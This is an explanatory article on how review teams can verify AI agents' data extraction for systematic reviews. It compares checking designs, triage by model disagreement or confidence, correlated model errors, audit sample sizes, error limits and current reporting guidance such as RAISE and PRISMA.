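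Half the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect. They made fewer corrections than the others, accepting more wrong figures but also rejecting fewer right ones. In the preprint's simple comparison, their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028). A regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes and time showed no difference. The experiment therefore shows that extra work makes people less willing to mark figures incorrect, but not that it makes them less accurate overall. Beck and colleagues' abstract, published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, mentions the fewer corrections and the extra wrong figures accepted, but not how accuracy changed.

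That is still probably a bad tradeoff for a systematic review. When a checker wrongly rejects a value, somebody usually reopens the paper and can fix the mistake, but a wrong value that the checker accepts goes into the meta-analysis. Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group judge the values and another correct the ones it flags, so that flagging an error takes no more effort than accepting it.

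Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, but the bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, so participants did not seem to become more trusting after a good start or more suspicious after a bad one.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their performance. Still, it seems unwise to have only an agent's developers or most enthusiastic users check its output.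 Beck and colleagues raise the same concern about AI researchers who evaluate automated systems.

### How far the experiment applies to reviews

The participants were lay people doing a short task. No group extracted the figures without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the AI's answer made people do worse than they would have on their own.

The error rate was also unrealistic, since four of the seven scored tables contained wrong figures. Suppose an agent fills in 1,000 values and 50 are wrong. A checker who accepts a third of the wrong values and rejects a tenth of the right ones would catch 33 errors, miss 17 and reject 95 right values. About three-quarters of the checker's rejections would be mistaken. These mistaken rejections take up time if the checker rereads the paper before changing anything, and add errors if the checker doesn't. The checker's accuracy might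 also change, because someone who rarely sees an error may look less closely.

Beck and colleagues' participants had the relevant table in front of them, but someone checking a trial report has to find the right place in a long document. Agents usually help by highlighting a passage. Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, warns that highlighting may lead a researcher to favour the marked text over the rest of the article. If the AI also extracts the value, the researcher is even further from the source. Macnamara also describes an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which reviewers believe they have considered everything about a study when they have considered only the PDF the AI read. A careful reviewer would also open the supplement, the preregistration and any earlier version.

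Macnamara's article makes an argument without testing it in an experiment, but it fits the finding that links to the source did not make human verifiers more accurate. It also cites research in which more detailed explanations increased people's trust in a system and sometimes led them to rely on it too much. A quotation with a paragraph of reasoning may therefore make a wrong value more convincing as well as easier to check.

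### Checking every value

In the simplest design, a person checks every value the agent has entered. *EviStreams* (2026) describes a thorough version of this, an open-source platform in which two reviewers independently check each value against a word-for-word quotation and a third settles any disagreement.

The two reviewers work independently of each other but not of the agent, because both see its proposed value. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, a second reviewer would help least with the errors that are hardest to catch. At the rates in Beck and colleagues' experiment, both reviewers would miss 3% of values with wrong digits, 5% of values from the wrong cell, and 48% of values that break a rule. Seeing the same suggestion can also make reviewers' mistakes more alike. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between people who have seen the same suggestion may make their work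 look better than it is, so a high agreement rate on such a platform is weak evidence that the table is correct.

Some direct evidence supports this design. Gartlehner and colleagues found that a model's draft with a human check was about as accurate as human-only extraction. The design's main weakness is probably omissions, because a checker has to search the whole paper to confirm that a value is missing, which is nearly as much work as extracting the item from scratch.

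### Extracting first and comparing afterwards

A person who fills in the form before seeing the agent's answers won't be influenced by them. The agent then acts as the second extractor, and someone resolves any differences by checking the source.

Helms Andersen and colleagues propose a workflow in which one person extracts the data, an AI tool extracts them separately, and a second person deals only with the discrepancies. They tested the tools but not the workflow. In July 2024, they gave Elicit and ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) 30 articles from three reviews and asked each tool for the population, the study design and one variable specific to the review, making 90 extractions per tool. Elicit found all the relevant data in 80 extractions and ChatGPT in 76. Both tools had little trouble with the population and study design. For the review-specific variable, which reviewers usually care about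 most, Elicit found all the relevant data in 22 of the 30 articles and ChatGPT in 21.

Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) also compared GPT-4o with human reviewers and reached a similar conclusion in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*.

The most important measure for this design is how often the person and the AI make the same mistake, because nobody adjudicates an item on which they agree. Helms Andersen and colleagues could not measure that because they treated the human extraction as correct, so they would have counted an error shared by the tool and the original reviewers as a success.

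They compared the two tools and found that errors "rarely overlap". The tools made the identical error only once, but on three other items both were wrong in different ways. Both therefore erred on four items, all involving tables, whereas unrelated errors would have produced one or two such items. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they don't show that the tools' errors were independent.

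The order of work matters for the AI as well as for the person. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) used a "manual-first, LLM-second" process to avoid automation bias (favouring an automated system's answer even when it is wrong). People extracted comparisons between methods from papers. GPT-4 then found the evidence for each comparison and classified whether its own reading agreed, and a person settled the disagreements. An AI that reads the human entries first may endorse them, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with most of the planted errors in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*. It's safer to give the agent an empty form and let software compare its table with the person's.

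Macnamara raises two further problems. If the person who extracts the data also keeps revising the agent's prompt until the answers look right, the agent may reproduce that person's interpretation. And a second person who only adjudicates disagreements will know less about the studies than someone who has extracted data from all of them, and may not notice, for example, that a paper gives different sample sizes in different sections. As a remedy, the adjudicator could extract all the data from the first few studies, and the team could finalize the prompt before the main extraction starts.

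This design saves less time than the others because it replaces only the second human extractor, while the first still fills in the whole form.

### Checking only the items that models disagree on

Triage means having a person check only the items flagged as possibly wrong, for example because two extractions differ.

Ahuja and colleagues based EviSearch's triage on a finding by Khan, Ayub and colleagues (2025), who had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extract 23 items from each of 17 publications on prostate cancer trials. The models agreed on 342 of 391 answers (87%), and about 94% of those were right. On the other 49, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%, so disagreement was a strong warning of error. But about 21 of the agreed answers were wrong too, compared with roughly 25 of Claude's answers where the models disagreed. A person who corrected every disagreement would therefore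 have removed only a little over half of Claude's errors.

Nearly all the errors the models agreed on were omissions. Their agreed values had a positive predictive value of 100% after rounding, but a sensitivity of only 92%.

Khan and colleagues also let each model see the other's answer and reconsider. This turned 25 of the 49 disagreements into agreements, but only 76% of those were right. About six wrong answers would no longer have shown up as disagreements. A team that uses disagreements to decide what to check should therefore record them before the models see each other's answers.

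EviSearch queues an item for review when its whole-document agent and search agent give different answers, or when its verifier can't reproduce the value. The queue contained 15.6% of all items and 40% of the table's errors, and 27% of the queued items were wrong. On the 133-item form, a reviewer would check about 21 items per trial and find about six that were wrong, while about eight other wrong items would go unreviewed.

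| What the reviewer checks | Share of items | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 91.70% |
| Random items | 15.6% | 93.00% |
| Random items from the search agent's table | 15.6% | 93.47% |
| The triage queue | 15.6% | 95.22% |
| The queue and all items both agents left empty | 63.4% | 98.04% |

Checking the queue is much better than checking the same number of items at random. Extending the review to items that both agents left empty is less efficient. It requires checking 47.8% of the items and adds 2.82 points of accuracy, barely more than the roughly 2.71 points from checking the same number of random items outside the queue. Omissions are worth checking for, but a team should probably start with the empty cells that the meta-analysis needs.

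All the accuracy figures after review are projections. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that the reviewer corrects every wrong item in the queue and, implicitly, leaves every correct one unchanged. If the reviewer missed a third of the errors, accuracy would rise to only about 94.0%. If the reviewer also introduced errors into a tenth of the correct items in the queue, accuracy would be about 92.9%, little more than a percentage point above the unreviewed table.

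The way EviSearch presents the queue could make such mistakes more likely. The reviewer sees the competing answers and a highlighted passage, and can resolve most items without searching the paper. But always picking the better of the two extracting agents' answers, across the whole table, would yield only 93.21%, so reaching 95.22% requires some answers that neither of them gave. The third agent may supply some of these, but for others the reviewer would have to read beyond the highlighted text, which Macnamara fears people won't do.

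The two tests are also less independent than they look, because Khan is one of EviSearch's developers and both tests used trials of the same type of prostate cancer.

### Checking only the items a model is unsure about

A model's confidence can also indicate which values need checking, and this requires only one extraction. *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews* (Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the company Evidence Prime. The system either accepts a value without human review, sends it to a person to check, or hides it so that the person extracts the item from scratch. The confidence threshold for acceptance differs between fields. The developers tuned these thresholds on one set of data, aiming for 95% accuracy, and tested them once on another.

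The test covered 272 fields. The system accepted 116 without human review, sent 154 for checking and hid two. Of the accepted values, 95.7% were right, so five were wrong. The finished table's reported accuracy of 98.2% also corresponds to five errors in 272 fields. No real reviewer took part, and that figure assumes that a person corrects every error in the other 156 fields.

The reported effort implies how many errors that person would have to catch. Nowak and colleagues count extracting a field by hand as one unit of work, checking a right value as 0.25 units, and checking and correcting a wrong one as 1.25. The average was 0.248 units per field, or about 67.5 units in total. The two hidden fields account for two units, and checking the 154 others takes at least 38.5. The remaining 27 units must come from corrections, at one unit each, so about 27 of the 154 values were wrong.

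The result depends heavily on how many of the 27 the reviewer catches.

| Reviewer | Errors left among the 154 checked | Errors accepted unseen | Accuracy of all 272 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects every error | 0 | 5 | 98.2% |
| Misses a third of errors | 9 | 5 | 94.9% |
| Misses a third and spoils 5% of right values | 15 | 5 | 92.6% |
| Misses 69%, as with the rule errors in the emissions tables | 19 | 5 | 91.2% |

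A reviewer who misses a third of errors would leave 14 in the table instead of five. Most of the 14 would be in fields the reviewer had checked, not in those the system accepted without review.

An imperfect reviewer doesn't necessarily make triage a worse choice, because the same reviewer would also miss errors when checking every field. The developers report that triage took 33.2% less effort than checking everything, which implies that the model made about 33 errors in all. A reviewer who checked all 272 fields and missed a third of those errors would leave 11, for an accuracy of 96.0%. Triage would take much less work and leave only three more errors, compared with five more if the reviewer were perfect.

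The test is small, so five errors among 116 accepted values are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 10%, and allowing for errors that cluster within papers would widen that range. The effort weights are also assumptions. They imply that checking every value takes 37% of the effort of manual extraction, whereas the median time per study in Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison was about two-thirds of the human-only time. If checking takes longer than Nowak and colleagues assume, triage saves more hours compared with checking everything, but using the agent saves fewer hours compared with manual extraction.

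### Why shared errors weaken triage

When people check only the items on which two models disagree, they miss any error that both models make. Suppose the first model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 items. If the second model repeats five of those errors, the other 45 go to a person, but if it repeats 30, only 20 do. In the second case the models also disagree less often, so the table looks more reliable although it contains just as many errors.

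Current models share many errors. In the knee surgery test by Vivekanantha and colleagues, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or both gave an answer that was not fully correct on 69 of 384 items. Neither answer was fully correct on 45 of those items, about five times as many as would be expected if the models' errors were unrelated.

Shared errors also limit how much a person can correct by choosing between two models' answers. Vivekanantha and colleagues support the two-model approach by saying that at least one model was fully correct on 365 items (95.1%), but their table adds up to 339 (88.3%). On the other 45 items, neither answer was fully correct, so the reviewer would have to go back to the paper.

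Using better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened more often with more accurate models, and with models that shared a developer or base architecture. Better models make fewer errors, but a larger share of the errors that remain may be common to all of them. If a team upgrades both of its models, disagreement between them could therefore catch a smaller share of errors.

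Choosing models from different developers seems sensible, but it isn't guaranteed to help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found that judges from different model families did not consistently make more diverse errors. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point helped very little. On one benchmark, the majority of judges was wrong on 319 items, and removing one group of judges with related errors made the majority right on 150 of them. Judging answers is a different task from extracting data, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

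EviSearch gives two agents that run on the same model different access to the document, which is another way to get variety. This should expose failed searches and values that appear only in figures, but not misreadings caused by the model itself or by an item definition that both agents follow. Ahuja and colleagues describe the agents' errors as partly correlated, which fits with 60% of errors falling outside the queue.

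Confidence has a similar limitation, since a model can be confident and wrong. A team could combine the two signals and have a person check an item if either signal flags it, but this would help only if the signals miss different errors.

### Comparing the three designs

Macnamara proposes randomly assigning researchers to work without AI or to use it as an assistant, a judge or an independent second coder. Until someone runs such a trial, a hypothetical table can at least show what the choice between designs depends on.

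Suppose a form has 1,000 items and the agent gets 80 wrong. Suppose also that a person who sees the agent's values while checking them misses a third of the errors, while a person who extracts from scratch gets 100 items wrong. An adjudicator in this example settles a tenth of the disagreements wrongly, and when the person and the agent are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. Triage is assumed to work as well as EviSearch's, picking out 15.6% of the items, which contain 40% of the errors. Checkers are assumed never to change a right value to a wrong one.

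| Design | Human work | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Check every value | 1,000 checks | 27 |
| Extract first, with unrelated errors | 1,000 extractions and 164 disagreements | 24 |
| Extract first, with half the agent's errors shared | 1,000 extractions and 100 disagreements | 50 |
| Check triaged items only | 156 checks | 59 |

Under these assumptions, extracting first leaves fewer errors than checking every value only if the person shares fewer than about 11 of the agent's 80 errors. The person may share more than that, given how many errors human partners failed to remove by comparing their work. The ranking also depends on how many errors the checker misses. A checker who missed only a sixth of them would leave 13, fewer than extracting first could leave here even with no shared errors. But a checker probably misses more omissions than wrong values, while a person who starts from an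 empty form has to look for every item.

Triage leaves the most errors but requires fewer than a sixth of the checks. It makes most sense for descriptive items, where an error matters less, while a person extracts or checks every number that goes into the meta-analysis.

A team can estimate how often its checkers miss errors by planting known errors among the agent's values, as Beck and colleagues suggest for future experiments. The planted errors should include numbers from the wrong arm or time point and false "not reported" entries, because a checker who catches every typing mistake may still miss those. The team also has to keep a list of the planted errors and restore the correct values before anyone pools the data.

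## Setting an error limit, auditing a sample and reporting the process

Before extraction starts, a review team should decide how many errors it can accept, while nobody knows which limit the agent will meet. Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute for testing the agent on the team's own papers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) mapped 222 studies of such tools, mostly published before 2025, and found that few had tested a tool in a real review.

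An invented review of 30 trials, with 100 data items per trial, can illustrate the whole procedure.

### Limits based on consequences

The team first sorts its 3,000 items by how a mistake would affect the result, then sets an error limit and a verification design for each group.

| Group | Items | Error limit | Verification | Audit sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers used in the meta-analyses | 600 | 1% | A person and the agent extract separately, and a second person settles differences | 300 |
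| Items that affect how readers interpret the results, such as dose, population and risk of bias | 900 | 3% | A person checks every item | 100 |
| Descriptive items, such as funding and number of centres | 1,500 | 5% | A person checks flagged items | 60 |

These limits are choices, but the team can estimate how they would affect results. If 1% of counts are wrong and the errors are independent, 33% of ten-trial meta-analyses (40 counts each) contain at least one error. In Xu and colleagues' audit, correcting the data changed statistical significance in 6.6% of the faulty meta-analyses. Multiplying 33% by 6.6% suggests that a 1% error rate would change significance in about 2% of such meta-analyses. The true figure is probably lower, because a typical faulty meta-analysis in that audit had problems in about a fifth of its trials. A limit of 0.25% would lower the estimate to 0.6%.

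Some numbers, such as event counts for a rare harm or the results of a trial that carries half the weight in a meta-analysis, should have a stricter error limit than the rest of their group. The limit also depends on the purpose of the review. Nussbaumer-Streit, Streit and Porritt (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence synthesis*, point out that people who commission rapid reviews already accept more uncertainty in exchange for speed.

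There is no agreed standard for setting an error limit. The closest are the thresholds in CESAR, a Cochrane study that compares AI tools with human-only work during updates of Cochrane reviews. Its protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), lets the researchers drop or add tools as results come in. Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* says they will drop a tool if its sensitivity for data extraction is below 92% or if more than 3% of its extractions contain a major error. Gartlehner's slides on the project, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, put the sensitivity boundary at 90%.

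People working without AI might not pass either version. In the earlier comparison on 63 studies, human-only extraction had a sensitivity of 86.5%, and AI with a human check had 89.4%. The CESAR boundaries are higher partly because they draw on a survey of what people expect of AI. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) reports that the expected accuracy for data extraction was 95%. The survey had 92 respondents, and some found the questions confusing.

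CESAR also has tougher targets, and one of them shows why a team should write out its rule in full. In Flemyng's table, a tool is stopped if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its major error rate is above 2%. But she explains that a tool should be stopped only if even its most optimistic estimate misses the target, which for an error rate means the lower end. A tool with 5 major errors in 500 items has an interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%, so it would fail the first rule but pass the second. A team deciding whether to accept an extraction table is safer using the upper end, because it then needs evidence that the error rate is low.

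### Piloting and fixing the system

The pilot should use a few papers with different layouts, such as one with a long results table, a scanned PDF and several reports of one trial. The team builds a reference standard for these papers and compares the agent's entries with it. Fixing a mismatch may require a clearer definition, a different prompt or a better parser.

The team then needs to test the revised system on papers not used for the revisions. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, list this separation among the special requirements for evaluating language models. Repeating the extraction on two or three papers also helps to identify items whose answers vary. The CESAR researchers plan ten runs in one day to measure this variation.

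After the pilot, the team freezes the model version, prompts, item definitions, settings and parser, and saves the agent's raw output. Suppliers can still change a commercial tool partway through a review, as Elicit did when it moved all its users to a new mode. If that happens, the team should repeat the test and separately audit the items extracted before and after the change.

### How many items to audit

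The audit comes after the human checks because the team will pool data from the checked table, not the agent's draft. An auditor extracts randomly chosen items from the papers without seeing the table's entries, then compares the results with those entries.

If a share *p* of the items is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, or about 3/*n*. For a sample of 300 items, the limit is 1%. If more than 1% of all items were wrong, fewer than 5% of samples that size would be free of errors.

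Each error in the sample raises the limit, or the number of items needed to stay below it.

| Errors found | Upper limit with 300 items | Items needed for a 1% limit | Items needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 | 60 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 475 | 95 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 | 126 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 775 | 155 |

An audit that allows no errors will reject many tables that meet the limit. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, a sample of 300 items will contain no errors only 22% of the time. Auditing 775 items and allowing up to three errors raises the chance of passing to 46%, but takes much more work. The team has to choose the sample size and the permitted number of errors in advance. If it keeps adding items until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

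The 3/*n* rule assumes that the sample is a small part of the table. In the invented review, the audit covers half of the 600 numbers used in the meta-analyses, so finding no errors supports a somewhat lower limit of four errors among the 600, or 0.7%.

The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only two-thirds of errors, finding none in 300 items supports an error limit of 1.5%.

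### Which items to audit

The team should draw a separate sample from each group. A random sample of 300 from the whole table would include only about 60 of the numbers used in the meta-analyses, and finding no errors in 60 items can only support an error limit of 5%. The overall error rate can also be misleading. If 24 of the 600 numbers used in the meta-analyses and 5 of the other 2,400 items are wrong, the error rate is 0.97% for the whole table but 4% for the numbers that matter most.

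Many teams instead check a fixed percentage of the data, often 10%. That would be 60 of the 600 numbers here, and fewer in a smaller review, although a smaller table needs nearly as large a sample to support the same limit. A percentage check also corrects only the errors it finds. In *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent*, seven people extracted data from Cochrane reviews by hand. Another person checked a random 10% and found "only several discrepancies". The researchers later extracted the same data again with software and found 34 discrepancies that needed correcting. A 10% sample would contain about three or four of these, so the first check may have measured the error rate fairly, but it left most of the errors in the table.

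The sample has to include empty cells, because an audit of filled cells can't find omissions. Suppose 120 of the 600 items are marked "not reported". The auditor searches the papers for 60 of them and finds three. That 5% rate suggests about six omissions among the 120. Six omissions are 1% of the 600 items, enough to reach the error limit even if every filled cell is correct. Checking empty cells is slow, but one reading of a paper and its supplement can cover all of them for that trial.

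The sample should also include items from every paper, because errors cluster and one badly parsed PDF may contain most of them. Auditing every item in a few papers is quicker, but an audit of 10 whole papers out of 30 would miss that PDF two times in three.

The design-effect formula used earlier for Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison also shows how much information an audit loses when errors cluster within papers. Suppose an auditor checks 30 items in each of 10 papers from a much larger review, and the correlation between errors in the same paper is 0.1. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 300 items provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. Finding no errors would support an error limit of 3.9% instead of 1%. The auditor can't estimate the correlation from a sample with no errors, so the safest approach is to spread the audit over all the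 papers.

### Estimating what reviewers miss

A team can measure how often its checkers miss errors by planting some in a copy of the table. Suppose it plants 30, and a checker finds 24 of them along with 40 real errors. The checker found 80% of the planted errors, so the 40 real errors are probably about 80% of all the real ones. That means the table had about 50 real errors, and about 10 are still in it. The estimate is rough, because with only 30 planted errors the true detection rate could be anywhere from 61% to 92%.

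The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose 15 of the 30 planted errors were typing errors, and the checker found them all. The other 15 were numbers from the wrong arm or false "not reported" entries, and the checker found nine. If most of the real errors are of the harder kind, the relevant detection rate is 60%. The estimated total is then about 67 errors, of which about 27 remain undetected.

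The other method, which needs no planted errors, has two people check the same items independently and compare the errors they find. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many they recapture. Suppose Ana finds 20 errors, Ben finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. Ana found 12 of Ben's 18, or two-thirds. If she also found two-thirds of all the errors, there are 30 in total.

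The general formula multiplies the two checkers' counts and divides by the number of errors both found, which gives an estimated total of 20 × 18 / 12 = 30 errors. Together the checkers found 20 + 18 − 12 = 26 different errors, so about four remain. With such small numbers, the total could plausibly be as high as 35.

The calculation assumes that the checkers find errors independently, meaning that Ana is no more likely to find an error that Ben found than one he missed. This is rarely quite true, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose a table has 40 errors, of which 20 are easy to see and 20 are hard. Each checker finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each finds 20. About 16 errors will be on both lists, so the formula gives an estimate of about 24 errors in total. Together the checkers have found nearly that many, so they would conclude that almost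 none remain, when about 16 do.

The estimate is too low when checkers tend to find the same errors, or when they see the same proposed value or highlighted passage. It is too high if they concentrate on different things, for instance if one reads mainly tables and the other mainly text, because they then find fewer errors in common than independent checkers would. When two people check an agent's output, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, so a team should treat it as a minimum. Neither checker will find an error that comes from a definition they both misread.

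### Accepting, re-extracting or falling back on people

If the upper limit from the audit is within the group's error limit, the team corrects any errors it found and accepts the group. If not, the team looks for a common cause. Suppose the audit finds three wrong death counts. If all three come from one paper with a misread table, the team should re-extract that paper and any others that the parser damaged in the same way. If they come from three papers but are all three-month counts entered as 12-month counts, the team must rewrite the item's definition and have the agent extract that item again for every trial.

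The team then audits a new random sample, because it has already corrected the old one. It should retry only once, because a table with an error rate right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one audit by luck but nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two. If the second audit fails, or the errors have no common cause, two people should extract the group independently. Another reason to abandon a tool, according to Flemyng, is that it still makes the work slower or harder after the normal training.

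Throughout the review, the team should log every change to the table. An entry for the hip fracture trial might record that a checker changed deaths in the exercise arm from 14 to 8 because the agent had used the wrong arm. It should also include the date of the change and the location of the correct number. The team should also log changes to prompts, definitions and software, and list the items it extracted again as a result. It can then calculate its error rates by cause from the log, which will also contain most of the information needed for the published report.

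### What current guidance requires

The most detailed guidance is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three papers by an international group of more than 30 authors. The papers cover recommendations for practice, building and evaluating tools, and selecting and using tools. The group posted a first version in September 2024 and the three-paper version in summer 2025. According to Thomas and Hair, the group had updated the papers twice and submitted them to a journal by April 2026.

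The third paper has reviewers assess a tool's purpose, data, validation, usability and documentation before they use it. They then decide whether to proceed, proceed with mitigations or stop. Reasons to stop include a lack of published validation in a relevant context and performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies. For every tool based on a language model, the current recommendation is to proceed with mitigations.

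Sources differ slightly on what this means for data extraction. Flemyng writes that a team must either have people verify the output or validate the tool within the review. Thomas and Hair require validation within the review for data extraction, and human verification for tasks such as drafting text. A team that tests the agent on the review's own papers and also has people check the entries would satisfy both.

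Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all produce reviews, adopted a joint position on AI. The *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) permits AI if review authors can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Review authors remain responsible for the result and should record the decision to use AI in the protocol. People must oversee the AI's use.

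The statement also requires authors to disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements, and it explicitly includes the extraction of numerical data. They should report the tool's name, version, dates of use, purpose and limitations, and the evidence that justifies using it. Where practical, they should publish the prompts, outputs and code. They must also declare their interests in the tool. Gartlehner's CESAR slides, for example, disclose that RTI International, one of his institutions, has invested in Nested Knowledge, which makes one of the tools being tested.

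For the invented review, a short disclosure might read as follows, with the agent's real name and version filled in.

> Agent X (version 2.1, run in March 2026) extracted 3,000 data items from 30 trials. One reviewer also extracted all 600 numbers in the meta-analyses without seeing the agent's entries, and a second reviewer resolved the differences by checking the trial reports. An audit of 300 of these numbers, including empty cells, found no errors, which supports an error rate below 1%. The audit could not detect errors that the auditor also made. The supplement contains the prompts, definitions, results for the other items and the change log.

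Under PRISMA 2020, the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews, authors should state how many people collected data from each report, whether they worked independently, and which automation tools they used. PRISMA does not yet have an official extension on using AI tools to conduct reviews. PRISMA-AI, which appears on its list of extensions, is still in development and is for reviews *of* AI interventions.

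Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025) proposed PRISMA-trAIce, a checklist for reporting the use of AI as a reviewing tool, in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*. Its items include the full prompts, the settings, the share of outputs that people verified, how the outputs were presented to reviewers and how reviewers resolved discrepancies. The article's text gives the number of items as 14, but its table lists 17.

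The PRISMA Executive, which oversees the official guidelines, does not endorse the PRISMA-trAIce checklist. In an August letter, *PRISMA-trAIce* (Moher, Page and colleagues, 2026), the Executive objects that the developers did not follow its consensus process and gave little information on how they chose the items. It also announces official guidance on AI tools, which was still in development. Until that guidance is published, a team can use the unofficial checklist as a reminder of what to record, but should report its compliance against PRISMA 2020. INCREASE, a separate checklist for reporting data extraction, is on the EQUATOR Network's list of *Reporting guidelines under development for systematic reviews*.

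These texts leave the main numerical decisions to the review team. The joint position tells authors to consider their "risk tolerance" for errors that affect the findings, but sets no error limit or audit size. Authors must also judge whether they are uncertain enough about a tool to need a pilot. The position doesn't settle whether an agent can replace one of the two people Cochrane requires for extracting outcome data. Its example of AI as a second reviewer concerns screening abstracts in rapid reviews, where a single person has an estimated 13% risk of excluding a relevant study. A Cochrane team that wants to count an agent as one of the two extractors should therefore ask its editors before registering the protocol.
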